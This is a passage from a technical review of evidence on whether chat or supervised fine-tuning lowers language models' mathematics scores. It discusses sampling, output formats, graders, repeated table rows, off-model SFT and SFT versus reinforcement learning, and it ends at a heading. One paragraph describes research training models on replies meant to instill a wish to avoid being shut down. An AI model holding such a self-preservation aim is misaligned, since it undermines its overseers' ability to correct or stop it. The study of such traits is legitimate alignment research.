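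On MedCalc, the base models led in six of the eight pairs when given no examples, and in seven when given one. On MATH-500, the small chat models scored much higher than their base versions. Llama3-3B rose from 29.0% to 67.2% after chat fine-tuning and SmolLM-3B from 72.0% to 86.2%, while the two versions of Kimi-K2 were only 0.4 points apart.

Munjal and colleagues also report that chat models did much worse on MATH-Perturb Hard than on MATH-500. Kimi-K2, for example, fell from 94.2% to 76.3%. They take this to suggest that the gains from chat fine-tuning don't generalise well. But their table gives these scores only for chat models, and the altered problems may be harder, so base models might have fallen just as far.

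### Varied answers against near copies

The appendix shows that the base and chat models generated their 20 answers in different ways. Each base model began each of its 20 answers with a different first token and then always took the most probable next token. Each chat model produced 20 ordinary samples at a temperature of 0.05.

At such a low temperature, the samples are nearly identical. The exponent 1/T is 20, so if the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the first becomes (0.6/0.4)²⁰, or about 3,300, times as likely as the second. The samples can still diverge where two tokens are almost equally likely, which may happen somewhere in a long solution.

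This difference in sampling can open a gap between two equally able models. Suppose that both solve 70% of the problems on every try and have a 0.1 chance per try of solving each of the others. With a single answer per problem, both have an expected score of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 73%. If one model makes 20 independent tries, its expected score rises to

0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.9²⁰) ≈ 0.96

If the other model's 20 answers are copies of a single try, its expected score stays at 73%. Sampling alone produces the 23-point gap. This is an extreme case, because the base models' answers were not fully independent and the chat models' answers were not exact copies.

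Chen and colleagues found with Codex that a higher temperature helps when k is large, and *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found the same. Within the usual range, though, the effect can be small. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) measured the pass@256 of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on 120 AIME problems and got 58.3% at a temperature of 0.4, 61.4% at 0.6 and 59.1% at 0.8. The setting of 0.05 is far below that range.

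On GSM8K, however, near copies can't fully explain the result. With eight examples, the chat version of Kimi-K2 scored 95.8%, apparently at the same temperature, so more varied answers could have added at most 4.2 points to that score. Something about the zero-shot condition must have made the model's individual answers fail more often. The low temperature would then have kept the other 19 tries from making up for those failures.

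### Lucky guesses on MedCalc

A model that varies its answers has a further advantage when a question has few possible answers. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) describes a probability test in which the correct answers took only 30 values. A base model given 8,192 tries per problem solved every one, which the paper attributes to the small number of possible answers.

Many clinical scores are small whole numbers. CHA₂DS₂-VASc, a stroke risk score, runs from 0 to 9. A model that picked one of those ten values at random would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of being right at least once in 20 independent tries. If it picked one value at random and repeated it 20 times, the chance would be only 10%.

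If luck helped the base models, their lead should be largest for risk, severity and diagnosis, where such point scores are common, and smaller for laboratory values and physical measurements, which usually come from formulas. The MedCalc results for the five largest models fit this pattern. The table shows each chat model's score minus its base model's, in points, when the prompt included one worked example.

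| Model | Laboratory | Physical | Risk | Severity | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −5.8 | +7.1 | −14.2 | −25.0 | −23.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | −1.5 | +1.7 | −7.9 | −16.3 | −13.3 |
| Llama3-70B | −7.0 | −12.1 | −39.2 | −27.5 | −41.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −0.3 | −0.8 | −10.4 | −12.5 | −18.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | −8.6 | −1.7 | −28.3 | −33.8 | −35.0 |

The zero-shot results contain an even clearer sign of guessing. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in the study, scored 93.3% on diagnosis, compared with 83.3% for the base version of Llama3-70B. The smaller model scored only 30.3% on laboratory values. Munjal and colleagues report only pass@20, without the single-answer scores that would show how much of the base models' lead depends on having 20 varied tries.

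### Chat scores that look too low

The two kinds of model also had different answer formats. The chat models had to write JSON, a data format with labelled fields, using one field for the reasoning and another for a short, direct answer. Their prompt also told them to generate "the required score", which makes sense for MedCalc but is odd for a math word problem. The base models could write freely. Qwen3-0.6B then extracted the first final answer it found in each output.

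Several zero-shot GSM8K scores suggest that something went wrong with this set-up. The chat versions of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2 all scored between 67.0% and 69.9%, although the largest has more than 100 times as many parameters as the smallest. The chat version of Qwen3-0.6B beat them all with 84.8%. Kimi-K2's chat version solved 94.2% of MATH-500, so it is hard to believe that it can't do a third of the grade-school problems in GSM8K.

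Scores from other teams also suggest that the chat model's score here is too low. The Llama3-70B chat model got 58.2% on GSM8K over 20 tries, but Alibaba's *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) gives 94.1% for the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) gives 76.0% for a Llama 3 chat model with only 8 billion parameters, using eight worked examples. The base model's 90.8% over 20 tries is plausible, since *K2-V2* (2025) lists 83.2% for Llama 3.0 70B and 81.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, apparently both base models.

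These teams used different prompts, and Munjal and colleagues may have tested a different release of Llama 3. Still, pass@20 can't be lower than the average score of the individual answers it is based on, so the 36-point gap between 94.1% in one set-up and 58.2% over 20 tries in another probably comes from the prompt, the output format or the scoring. The same chat model scored 91.5% with eight examples, which is close to Alibaba's figure.

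### How much a required format costs

The JSON requirement may have contributed to this result. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open-weight chat models on the same problems with and without a required output format. Asking for JSON lowered MATH-500 scores by 1.0 to 11.9 points. Qwen3-8B, which scored 84.0% when it could answer freely, lost 9.1 points. Adding software that prevents invalid JSON lowered scores only slightly further on average, so most of the loss came from the request itself.

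Across all tests and formats, 71% of the formatted answers were shorter than the free ones, and correct answers were most likely to become wrong when the length changed a lot. Most of the loss disappeared when a model solved the problem freely and converted its answer in a second step, so the required format had suppressed the ability without erasing it. Three of the four closed models that Lee and colleagues tested, all newer ones, lost little or nothing when asked for a format.

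Requiring JSON output lowers scores less on easy problems. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found that JSON changed the scores of four closed models by at most 4 points on 100 GSM8K problems. On 100 of the hardest MATH problems, JSON lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 88.7% to 52.5% and GPT-4o-mini's from 62.3% to 34.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's hardly changed. Haiku scored 80.7% when a prompt asked for the same detailed content in ordinary prose, so the length of the instructions explains only a small part of its loss. Haiku's JSON answers were often cut off by the token limit. GPT-4o-mini still lost 28 points when allowed four times as many tokens, with no answers cut off.

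Fan required far more JSON fields than Munjal and colleagues, who required two. *R³L* (2026) reports results for a simpler change of format. Chat versions of Qwen2.5 lost about 7 points on GSM8K when they had to put their answers between tags instead of in their usual LaTeX box, while Llama 3.2 3B lost almost nothing. These experiments suggest that requiring JSON would lower a strong chat model's GSM8K score by a few points, but not by 30.

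Eight worked examples also removed nearly all of the gap that Munjal and colleagues found, whereas Lee and colleagues found that most of the performance loss from a required format remained even with examples. This makes it less likely that having to write JSON was the main problem. Some chat models may instead have written answers that the grader did not accept, such as "18 dollars" where it expected "18". Worked examples would show the models that they should write only the number. Such a mismatch could also explain why four very different models all failed about a third of the problems. This explanation is a guess, because Munjal and colleagues checked a sample of MATH-500 answers by hand but describe no such check for GSM8K.

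A small change in format can shift scores this much when it interacts badly with the rest of the prompt. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a model with a billion parameters, tested the base version with and without a marker that cues it to begin reasoning. Adding the marker lowered its GSM8K score from 80.5% to 46.1% and raised its MATH-500 score from 60.7% to 73.4%. The developers suspect that the worked examples, written in the style of MATH, were a poor fit for GSM8K. The 34-point loss occurred with no change to the model's weights and is larger than any GSM8K gap that Munjal and colleagues found.

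### Two graders, two conclusions

On MATH-500, the size of the gap depends on which program grades the answers. Munjal and colleagues used a standard grader and a newer one, Math-Verify, both of which check whether two mathematical expressions are equal. The table again gives the base model's score first.

| Model | Standard grader | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 75.0 → 78.0 | 73.8 → 79.0 |
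| SmolLM-3B | 72.0 → 86.2 | 70.2 → 81.8 |
| Llama3-3B | 29.0 → 67.2 | 33.6 → 64.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.8 → 73.4 | 83.0 → 83.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 88.8 → 78.0 | 85.2 → 84.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 52.6 → 59.8 | 53.2 → 56.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89.8 → 95.2 | 86.0 → 89.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 93.8 → 94.2 | 89.0 → 88.6 |

With Math-Verify, the base model's lead shrinks from 10.8 points to 0.8 for Qwen3-14B, and a 12.4-point lead disappears for Qwen3-8B. Under this scoring, no base model beats its chat version by more than 0.8 points, which is well within the margin of error for 500 problems.

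Math-Verify makes mistakes too. In one case that Munjal and colleagues checked by hand, it treated two ways of writing ¼ in LaTeX as different, while the standard grader accepted both. In another, both graders rejected the answer "C" because the reference had the letter in brackets. The choice of grader also affects how well the chat models seem to do on altered problems. Qwen3-14B scored 39.8% on MATH-Perturb Hard with the standard grader and 68.1% with Math-Verify.

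Grading errors can affect whole families of models. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes a public ranking whose grader detected answers only in one exact closing sentence. When the company regraded all 3,751 models with Math-Verify, their scores on hard MATH problems rose by 4.66 points on average. Qwen models' scores more than doubled, and DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled. The DeepSeek models usually put their answers in a LaTeX box, where the old grader could not detect them.

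Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how this kind of error distorts comparisons between a base model and a version trained with RLVR. Lyu kept the outputs fixed and changed only the extractor, the program that finds the final answer. If g_rep is the gain that a published extractor reports and g_fix is the gain found by a single extractor that reads both models' usual formats, then

format gain = g_rep − g_fix

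Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on 500 multiple-choice science questions by 30.6 points when the answer extractor accepted only boxed answers. With Lyu's extractor, the gain was 9.8 points, so the other 20.8 points, or 68% of the gain, came from formatting. The base model had often stated the right answer in a sentence, and training taught it to put the answer in a box. Two other extractors, applied to the same outputs, gave a gain of 1.0 point and a loss of 1.8 points.

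Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice tests, answer format accounted for 82% of the reported gain. Format had almost no effect on GSM8K and MATH-500 when extractors read only the boxed answer, because both versions already boxed nearly all their answers. For a pair of 32-billion-parameter models, format accounted for only 2.1% of the gain. Format therefore does not explain every difference between a base model and its descendant, but it matters when the two present their answers differently, as Munjal and colleagues required them to do.

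### Prompts that hide what a base model can do

In studies of reasoning training, measurement errors often favour the trained model. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) compared the starting scores reported in recent papers with official figures and found that many of the reported scores were far too low. In several cases, the starting model, when properly tested, did better than the trained model. Better prompts, a suitable temperature and more flexible answer extraction could make up the shortfall in the starting scores without any training.

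Chat templates are one cause of this problem. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the official template sharply lowered the mathematics scores of two Qwen2.5 base models. For the mathematical model, much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score it had reached without the template. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), adding one worked example to the prompt raised the same model's MATH-500 score from 51.0% to 75.4%. Without the example, the model often repeated itself at the end of an answer and may never have given a final result.

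Even the same token limit can affect two models differently. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) compared a small reasoning model with two models developed from it through further reinforcement learning. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the starting model hit the limit in 30.6% of its answers, while one of the further-trained models hit it in 2.0%. Doubling the limit halved the starting model's rate.

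A method can also seem to improve reasoning when it only repairs the answer format. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) re-examined a system that chooses which layers of a network to skip or repeat for each question. Under the original set-up, its gain came only from fixing the format. When the prompt already fixed the format, the system's first choice was to run the network as usual.

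Munjal and colleagues avoided many of these problems for their base models by using varied answers and a flexible reader. They did not give the chat models the same help, so their results may instead be biased toward the base models.

### Repeated rows in the MedCalc tables

Munjal and colleagues tested the models on MedCalc with a direct prompt and with one that asked for step-by-step thinking. All eight base models have exactly the same scores in the tables for both prompts, in every category. The team may have run the base models once and used the results twice, but they do not explain the match. This matters because some of the largest gaps between base and chat models came from the direct prompt. Kimi-K2's chat version scored 38.0% with the direct prompt and 70.1% when asked to think step by step, while its base score stayed at 76.2%.

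Other matches are harder to explain and look like copying errors. In the zero-shot table, the base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B, which come from different companies, have identical scores in six of the seven categories. With one example, the base version of Qwen3-0.6B has the same score in every category as Qwen3-8B has with none.

If so, they affect some of the study's main results. SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B show the largest zero-shot gaps on MedCalc, at 22.6 and 33.1 points. Their base models score about 62%, well above the 51.7% of the much larger Llama3-70B. They are also the only two base models whose scores fell when the prompt included an example, which would make sense if their zero-shot scores belonged to another model. The chat model won with an example in only one pair, Qwen3-0.6B, and that result also depends on a repeated row.

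### Which findings hold up

Munjal and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They write that their results depend on the grader, the prompt and the sampling settings, that their hand checks were small, and that they can't tell which part of chat fine-tuning caused the differences. They left testing chat models with the same sampling method for future work. They set out to test whether chat models still win when base models get a stronger sampling method. That comparison is reasonable for someone choosing between two systems, but it can't isolate what fine-tuning did to reasoning.

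The comparison's most reliable finding is that the small chat models beat their base models on MATH-500. Llama3-3B and SmolLM-3B show large gains under both graders, even though the base models' answers were more varied. Part of the gain may still come from the chat models writing answers in a form that the graders can parse.

The high GSM8K scores of the large base models are also credible. Six of the eight base models solved, with 20 tries, at least 93% of the problems in one or both prompt settings, which fits the idea that pretraining already provides much of this ability. The scores don't measure how reliably a base model would solve a problem in one try, and some of the problems may have been in the pretraining text.

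In this set-up, the chat models did depend on worked examples, which raised the scores of all but the smallest by 18 to 33 points. But they may have needed the examples to see how to write the answer. The near tie with eight examples is evidence against a large loss of grade-school arithmetic, and there is no clear loss on MATH-500 when Math-Verify is used. The base models' lead on MedCalc is too uncertain to use as evidence until someone checks the repeated rows and gives both versions equally varied answers.

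## Experiments in which chat training data lower mathematics scores

A researcher can test whether chat data lower a mathematics score by fine-tuning copies of one base model on different datasets and giving every copy the same problems. *How Far Can Camels Go?* reports such an experiment with the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA and twelve instruction datasets. Each GSM8K prompt included eight worked examples with written steps, and the base model solved 14.5% of the problems.

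| Dataset | Source of the answers | Average answer length | GSM8K score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoT | People, with written reasoning | 53 | 40.0 |
| ShareGPT | Various chat models | 358 | 27.0 |
| Flan V2 | Standard language tasks | 31 | 20.0 |
| Dolly | People | 91 | 18.0 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 162 | 16.5 |
| Open Assistant | People | 213 | 15.0 |
| Code-Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 68 | 13.5 |
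| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | 29 | 11.0 |
| Baize | ChatGPT | 53 | 10.0 |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 65 | 9.5 |
| Unnatural Instructions | An earlier GPT-3 model | 24 | 8.0 |
| SuperNI | Standard language tasks | 39 | 4.0 |

Six datasets lowered the score, even though the worked examples showed the model how to write out its steps. The scores are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests a sample of 200 problems and a standard error of about 2.5 points for the base model. The drop after SuperNI is much larger than that error. The drop after Alpaca, taken by itself, could be due to chance.

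According to the paper, scores fall because many of these datasets contain few or no step-by-step solutions, so the model forgets some of its ability to write them. Comparing Alpaca with GPT4-Alpaca gives a rough test of this explanation. The two datasets have the same number of examples and apparently the same instructions, but GPT-4's answers are two and a half times as long, and the model trained on them scored 7 points higher. Flan V2 fits the explanation less well, since its answers are among the shortest and the score still rose.

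Some of the loss after SuperNI training may be due to answer format. The same training cut the score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, from 39.3% to 4.5%. Many of those tasks offer only a few possible answers, so a model that guessed in the right format should have scored above 4.5%.

### Training on bare answers

Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found lower mathematics scores after narrower training. They fine-tuned three models on medical exam questions (MedQA), common-sense questions about short passages (CosmosQA), or GSM8K itself. The table shows how many GSM8K problems each model then solved when told to reason step by step.

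| Training data | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.8 | 94.6 |
| MedQA | 69.8 | 60.4 | 93.4 |
| CosmosQA | 50.8 | 70.2 | 93.4 |
| GSM8K | 67.8 | 73.0 | 91.8 |

The MedQA and CosmosQA examples gave answers without reasoning. After training on them, the Llama model often wrote poor reasoning even when prompted to reason in steps. Asked about a patient with a painful eye, one fine-tuned version produced a numbered list that kept repeating that the patient had pain and blurry vision and needed attention.

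The GSM8K examples included reasoning, but training on them also lowered Llama's score with step-by-step instructions, to 67.8%. When the prompt asked for the answer alone, the same training raised accuracy from 50.7% to 65.0%. The two scores may have ended up close because the model learned to write the dataset's terse solutions whatever the prompt requested.

All three models had already been fine-tuned for chat, although Lobo and colleagues call them "pre-trained". The experiment therefore shows what further training on a narrow task can do to a small chat model. GPT-4 lost at most 2.8 points.

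### Learning from another model's replies

An informal study published online in 2026 investigated why training on ordinary chat replies might affect mathematics. It used "off-model SFT", which means fine-tuning a student model on replies written by a different model, the teacher. The students trained on the teachers' new replies to the Alpaca prompts. The students included three Qwen3 chat models with 4, 30 and 235 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.1. The teachers ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

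Most of the training used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide, so together they contain far fewer numbers than W and can change W only in a limited way.

The researchers then gave each student 200 problems from each of four tests. IFEval checks whether a reply follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit. On MMLU, the multiple-choice test described earlier, each student answered with a single token. The other two tests were MATH-500 and a set of olympiad problems, which usually need long solutions.

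Scores on IFEval and MMLU mostly held. On MATH-500 and the olympiad problems, some students scored much lower than before, while other student-teacher pairs lost little. With 200 problems, the standard error of a score can reach 3.5 points, so small differences between pairs may be noise. However, the loss grew with the difficulty level of the MATH-500 problems, which is consistent with the training having harmed long reasoning in particular. Removing the few mathematical prompts from Alpaca made no difference, so bad mathematics in the training data was not the cause.

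### Three explanations that fit poorly

One possible explanation is that the student imitates a weaker teacher, inferring the teacher's ability from its chat replies and then solving mathematics problems at that level. This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen students also lost accuracy after training on replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are both stronger than the students. The researchers also fitted a line relating each student's accuracy loss to the gap in ability between student and teacher. The line reaches zero loss only when the teacher is about 13 points better than the student, so it predicts a substantial loss even when the two are equally good. Weaker teachers did tend to cause larger losses, but the Llama models account for most of that pattern. Without them, the correlation falls to 0.389.

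Another possibility is that the teacher's text surprises the student, and that fitting surprising text pushes the weights a long way in unhelpful directions. The usual measure of surprise is perplexity. For a text of n tokens it is

exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the student was as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The perplexity of a teacher's replies was only weakly related to how much they lowered mathematics scores. The researchers also trained students on teacher-generated lists of three-digit numbers, which had higher perplexity than the chat replies but lowered scores much less. The lists also differ from chat in other ways, but they show that a student can fit high-perplexity text without a large drop in its mathematics score.

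The third explanation is that SFT acts as noise. Training on off-model text may produce erratic updates that disturb the weights almost at random, in which case the model should do worse everywhere. To test this, the researchers labelled half the training examples "mode A" and the other half "mode B" in the system message. Mode A examples contained the student's own replies, and mode B examples contained the teacher's. The trained student did badly on mathematics when the system message specified mode B, but about as well as before when it specified mode A. The same weights produced both results, so the training had not simply damaged them at random.

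### An unfamiliar reasoning style

The researchers favour a fourth explanation, that the student adopts a style of reasoning it can't use well. Style here means habits such as how a model breaks up a problem, what it checks and how it sets out its working. Qwen models, for example, use LaTeX and structured headings in mathematics and often in ordinary chat. After training on Llama 8B's chat replies, they stopped using this formatting in mathematics as well as in chat.

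The strongest test of this idea gave the damaged student models a small amount of further training on their own earlier replies to generic chat prompts. Scores usually recovered quickly, even though these replies did not teach the mathematics in the tests. Such a recovery would be unlikely if the first round of training had destroyed the skill.

Prefilling, which means supplying the first part of a model's answer and letting the model continue, also helped. The researchers took openings from the original Qwen model's solutions and gave them to the Qwen student that had learned from Llama. As the openings got longer, the student's score rose much faster than the scores of Llama models given the same openings. The comparison with Llama models is needed because an opening can contain part of the solution, which would help any model.

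The researchers also trained two Qwen3 models with a separate reasoning mode on the teacher's replies, with reasoning switched off, then switched it on for the mathematics problems. The models' scores fell less, presumably because the training had not included any reasoning text. A separate reasoning mode does not always give this protection. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on chemistry, mathematics and code examples with empty reasoning blocks. The model largely stopped producing explicit reasoning, and the effect was often greatest in the subject of the training data. Reasoning mostly survived when the training left the reasoning block out of the loss.

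The researchers also tried to prevent students from absorbing the teacher's style. They put examples of the teacher's replies into the prompt during training and removed them for the test. A student can match the teacher by copying the examples, so training should change its default style less. This reduced the damage in Qwen 235B and DeepSeek but did less for Llama 70B and Qwen 4B. Examples from a model other than the teacher never helped.

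One result complicates this account. When students trained on their own replies written in a pirate's voice, their scores barely fell, except on IFEval, where the voice itself broke some instructions. Pirate talk is surely an unfamiliar style for solving equations, but perhaps it changes the vocabulary and leaves the student's usual sequence of steps and checks alone. If so, "style" has to mean more than wording. The study did not isolate which habits matter.

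### Where recovery was incomplete

LoRA can only add a limited correction to the weights, so it might be unusually bad at erasing anything. The researchers therefore repeated parts of the study on their students with fewer than 100 billion parameters, using full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. The mathematics scores fell again. Further training on their own replies fully restored the Qwen students' scores but only partly restored Llama 70B's. Llama 70B also did badly in both modes of the two-mode test, so the evidence against noise as an explanation is weaker for that model.

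The gap between the original Qwen 30B and the version trained on Llama 8B's replies narrowed as the researchers gave each model more tries per olympiad problem, but some of it remained at 64 tries, the most they allowed. Reinforcement learning on olympiad problems restored the performance of some student models but not others. The researchers suspect that better settings would have recovered more.

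All the students had already been through post-training, and the researchers' explanation depends on this. They argue that reinforcement learning had taught each student to reason in its own style, which the SFT then replaced. A base model has had little or no such training, and its pretraining text contains many writers' styles, so the study applies to base models only by analogy. The analogy has some force because chat fine-tuning usually starts by training a base model on answers it did not write.

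### Separating the content from the author

Replies from different teachers differ in content as well as style. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, reduced the differences in content by starting with one set of GPT-4.1 replies, designed to teach concern for animals or a wish to avoid being shut down. Either GPT-4.1 or the student, Qwen3.5-4B, then rewrote these replies to make the reasons more explicit. Students trained on their own rewrites kept more of their accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than students trained on GPT-4.1's rewrites.

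Training on rewrites by the more capable Claude Sonnet 5 also lowered accuracy, while rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger relative of the student, hurt accuracy about as little as the student's own. This is evidence that a teacher's similarity to the student matters more than its ability. However, training on the student's own rewrites instilled the intended trait less strongly, so it may have hurt accuracy less partly because it changed the model less.

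In a second experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3-32B on a mix of Claude Opus's replies and Qwen's own answers to unrelated instructions. Adding Qwen's answers recovered most of the lost accuracy on GPQA. Replacing them with Claude Sonnet's answers to the same prompts did not, which suggests that the benefit came from Qwen having written the answers rather than from extra practice with ordinary instructions.

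### What instruction data change in a base model

In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) trained true base models, mainly Llama 2, on Alpaca and other instruction datasets. They then fed each fine-tuned model's answers back through its base model to measure how likely the base model was to choose the same tokens. With LoRA, the two models' choices largely matched except near the start of sentences, where the fine-tuned model had learned new openings and stylistic words. Full fine-tuning changed token choices throughout the answers.

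Those deeper changes made answers worse. A model trained with LoRA on 1,000 examples gave more factual and more helpful answers than one fully fine-tuned on 326,000. The fully fine-tuned models also copied phrases from loosely related training examples. One model's answer to a question about the longest word in English was "Hooptown U.S.A.", a nickname from a training example about Spokane.

Ghosh and colleagues judged open-ended answers with GPT-4 and human experts and ran no mathematics benchmarks. They found LoRA fairly harmless, whereas in the off-model study LoRA was enough to damage mathematics. The two results may be compatible, because a change of style may do little harm to a factual answer but a lot to a long solution, in which each step depends on the text before it. Ghosh and colleagues also used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, five times the one Lambert cites for the SFT of OLMo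 2. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, found that a smaller learning rate can greatly reduce the loss of general ability from fine-tuning on a specialised subject, so some of the damage from full fine-tuning may have been avoidable.

### The same questions, with SFT or reinforcement learning

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics questions using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For SFT, the larger Qwen3-32B wrote one set of solutions with its long "thinking" mode on and another with it off, and the team kept only the solutions with correct answers.

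| Test | Base | SFT, thinking on | SFT, thinking off | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
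| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning raised scores on every test in the table. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raised them on MATH-500, AIME and GPQA but lowered them on programming, instruction following and even OlympiadBench, although the training consisted entirely of correct mathematics.

Some of these losses probably come from answers in the wrong format. HaluEval asks for a yes-or-no judgement, so a score of 2.3% is far below guessing and suggests that the model seldom answered in the expected form. When asked to write a resignation email, the model trained on long solutions filled its output with words typical of that style of mathematical reasoning, such as "wait" and "alternatively".

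Huan and colleagues measured how far each method had moved the model with the KL divergence, which compares two sets of token probabilities p and q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) )

A model's divergence from the base model is zero when the two are identical. On MATH-500, it was 0.372 after SFT with thinking off and 0.084 after reinforcement learning. On IFEval, which is unrelated to the training questions, it was 0.283 after SFT and 0.019 after reinforcement learning.

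The training objectives help explain the difference. SFT raises the probability of every token in the teacher's solution, and its push on a token's raw score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the student already gives that token. A token the student would choose 90% of the time gets a push of 0.1, while one it would choose 1% of the time gets a push of 0.99. SFT therefore pushes hardest on the tokens the student was least likely to choose. Reinforcement learning can only reward text the model has written itself, so it mostly shifts probability among outputs that were already fairly likely.

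*RL's Razor*, by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, found that how much a model forgets depends on its KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task. Among the many ways to solve that task, reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original model. Researchers who varied the components of reinforcement learning separately also attributed its resistance to forgetting to the use of the model's own current outputs as training data, rather than to the KL penalty. In their SFT experiments, training on outputs collected once from the original model was not enough to prevent forgetting, but generating fresh outputs at the start of each pass through the data reduced it substantially.

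### Checkpoints taken too early

The losses Huan and colleagues found may also reflect how briefly they trained. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 long solutions by Qwen3-32B. After one epoch, or pass through the data, they saw the same pattern as Huan and colleagues, with large gains in mathematics and small gains or losses elsewhere. When they continued to eight epochs, many scores that had dipped early recovered and finished above the base model's. LiveCodeBench rose from 37.5% to 55.1% and IFEval from 64.2% to 68.9%.

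Early in training the model wrote very long solutions that kept returning to unproductive ideas, and its scores were often lowest when its answers were longest. Later, as its scores rose, it wrote shorter solutions and checked its work more effectively. An evaluator who tests an early checkpoint could therefore mistake the temporary drop in scores for a lasting one. More training does not always help, though. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or got worse on every test, and training for 16 epochs at a high, constant learning rate eventually lowered even the 14-billion-parameter model's mathematics scores.

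The solutions in the training data also affected scores. The next table shows MATH-500 scores for three base models after eight epochs of training on different datasets. The first three datasets use the same questions. Countdown is a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

| Training data | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | InternLM2.5-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 76.8 | 53.7 |
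| Long reasoning and final solution | 95.1 | 90.1 | 80.3 |
| Final solution only | 82.4 | 77.4 | 57.9 |
| Human-written solutions | 74.8 | 72.5 | 45.7 |
| Long reasoning about Countdown | 91.5 | 87.6 | 54.5 |

Training on the human-written solutions, from a collection called NuminaMath, lowered the scores of all three base models. These solutions are short and sometimes skip steps, and Ren and colleagues attribute the drop to their uneven quality. Familiarity could also be part of the reason for the Qwen students, since the better solutions came from a larger Qwen model. That is less likely for InternLM, which comes from a different developer and showed the same difference. The drops in the two Qwen models' mathematics scores are small for a test of 500 problems, but the same training cut their programming scores from 37.5% to 20.4% and from 29.1% to 7.9%.

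Ren and colleagues also ran SFT and reinforcement learing from the same 14-billion-parameter base model, with the same questions and number of updates. This time SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, and results on general abilities were mixed. The advantage Huan and colleagues found for reinforcement learning therefore depends partly on how long the SFT runs and whose solutions it uses. The comparison doesn't show that SFT is the better method, because the two runs used different amounts of computation and reinforcement learning is sensitive to its settings.

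## Whether the lost reasoning is erased or hidden

A fine-tuned model may solve fewer problems because it reasons worse or because it answers without reasoning. Most of the experiments above scored only final answers, so they cannot separate these causes. Sheikh (2026) measured them separately in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, then tested whether a little more training would restore the lost reasoning.

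### Forced and free accuracy

Sheikh used Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a base model that sometimes writes its reasoning in a marked block before it answers. Free accuracy is the share of correct answers when the model may continue the prompt in any way. Forced accuracy is the share when Sheikh starts each response with the marker that opens the reasoning block. The marker contains no information about the problem, so it can only bring out an ability the model already has.

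The test used 221 MATH-500 problems from the three hardest levels, all with whole-number answers. The base model's forced accuracy was 94.7% and its free accuracy was 74.7%, so free answers understated its ability by 20 points even before any fine-tuning. It opened a reasoning block in only 39% of its free answers.

### Instruction tuning on the plain base model

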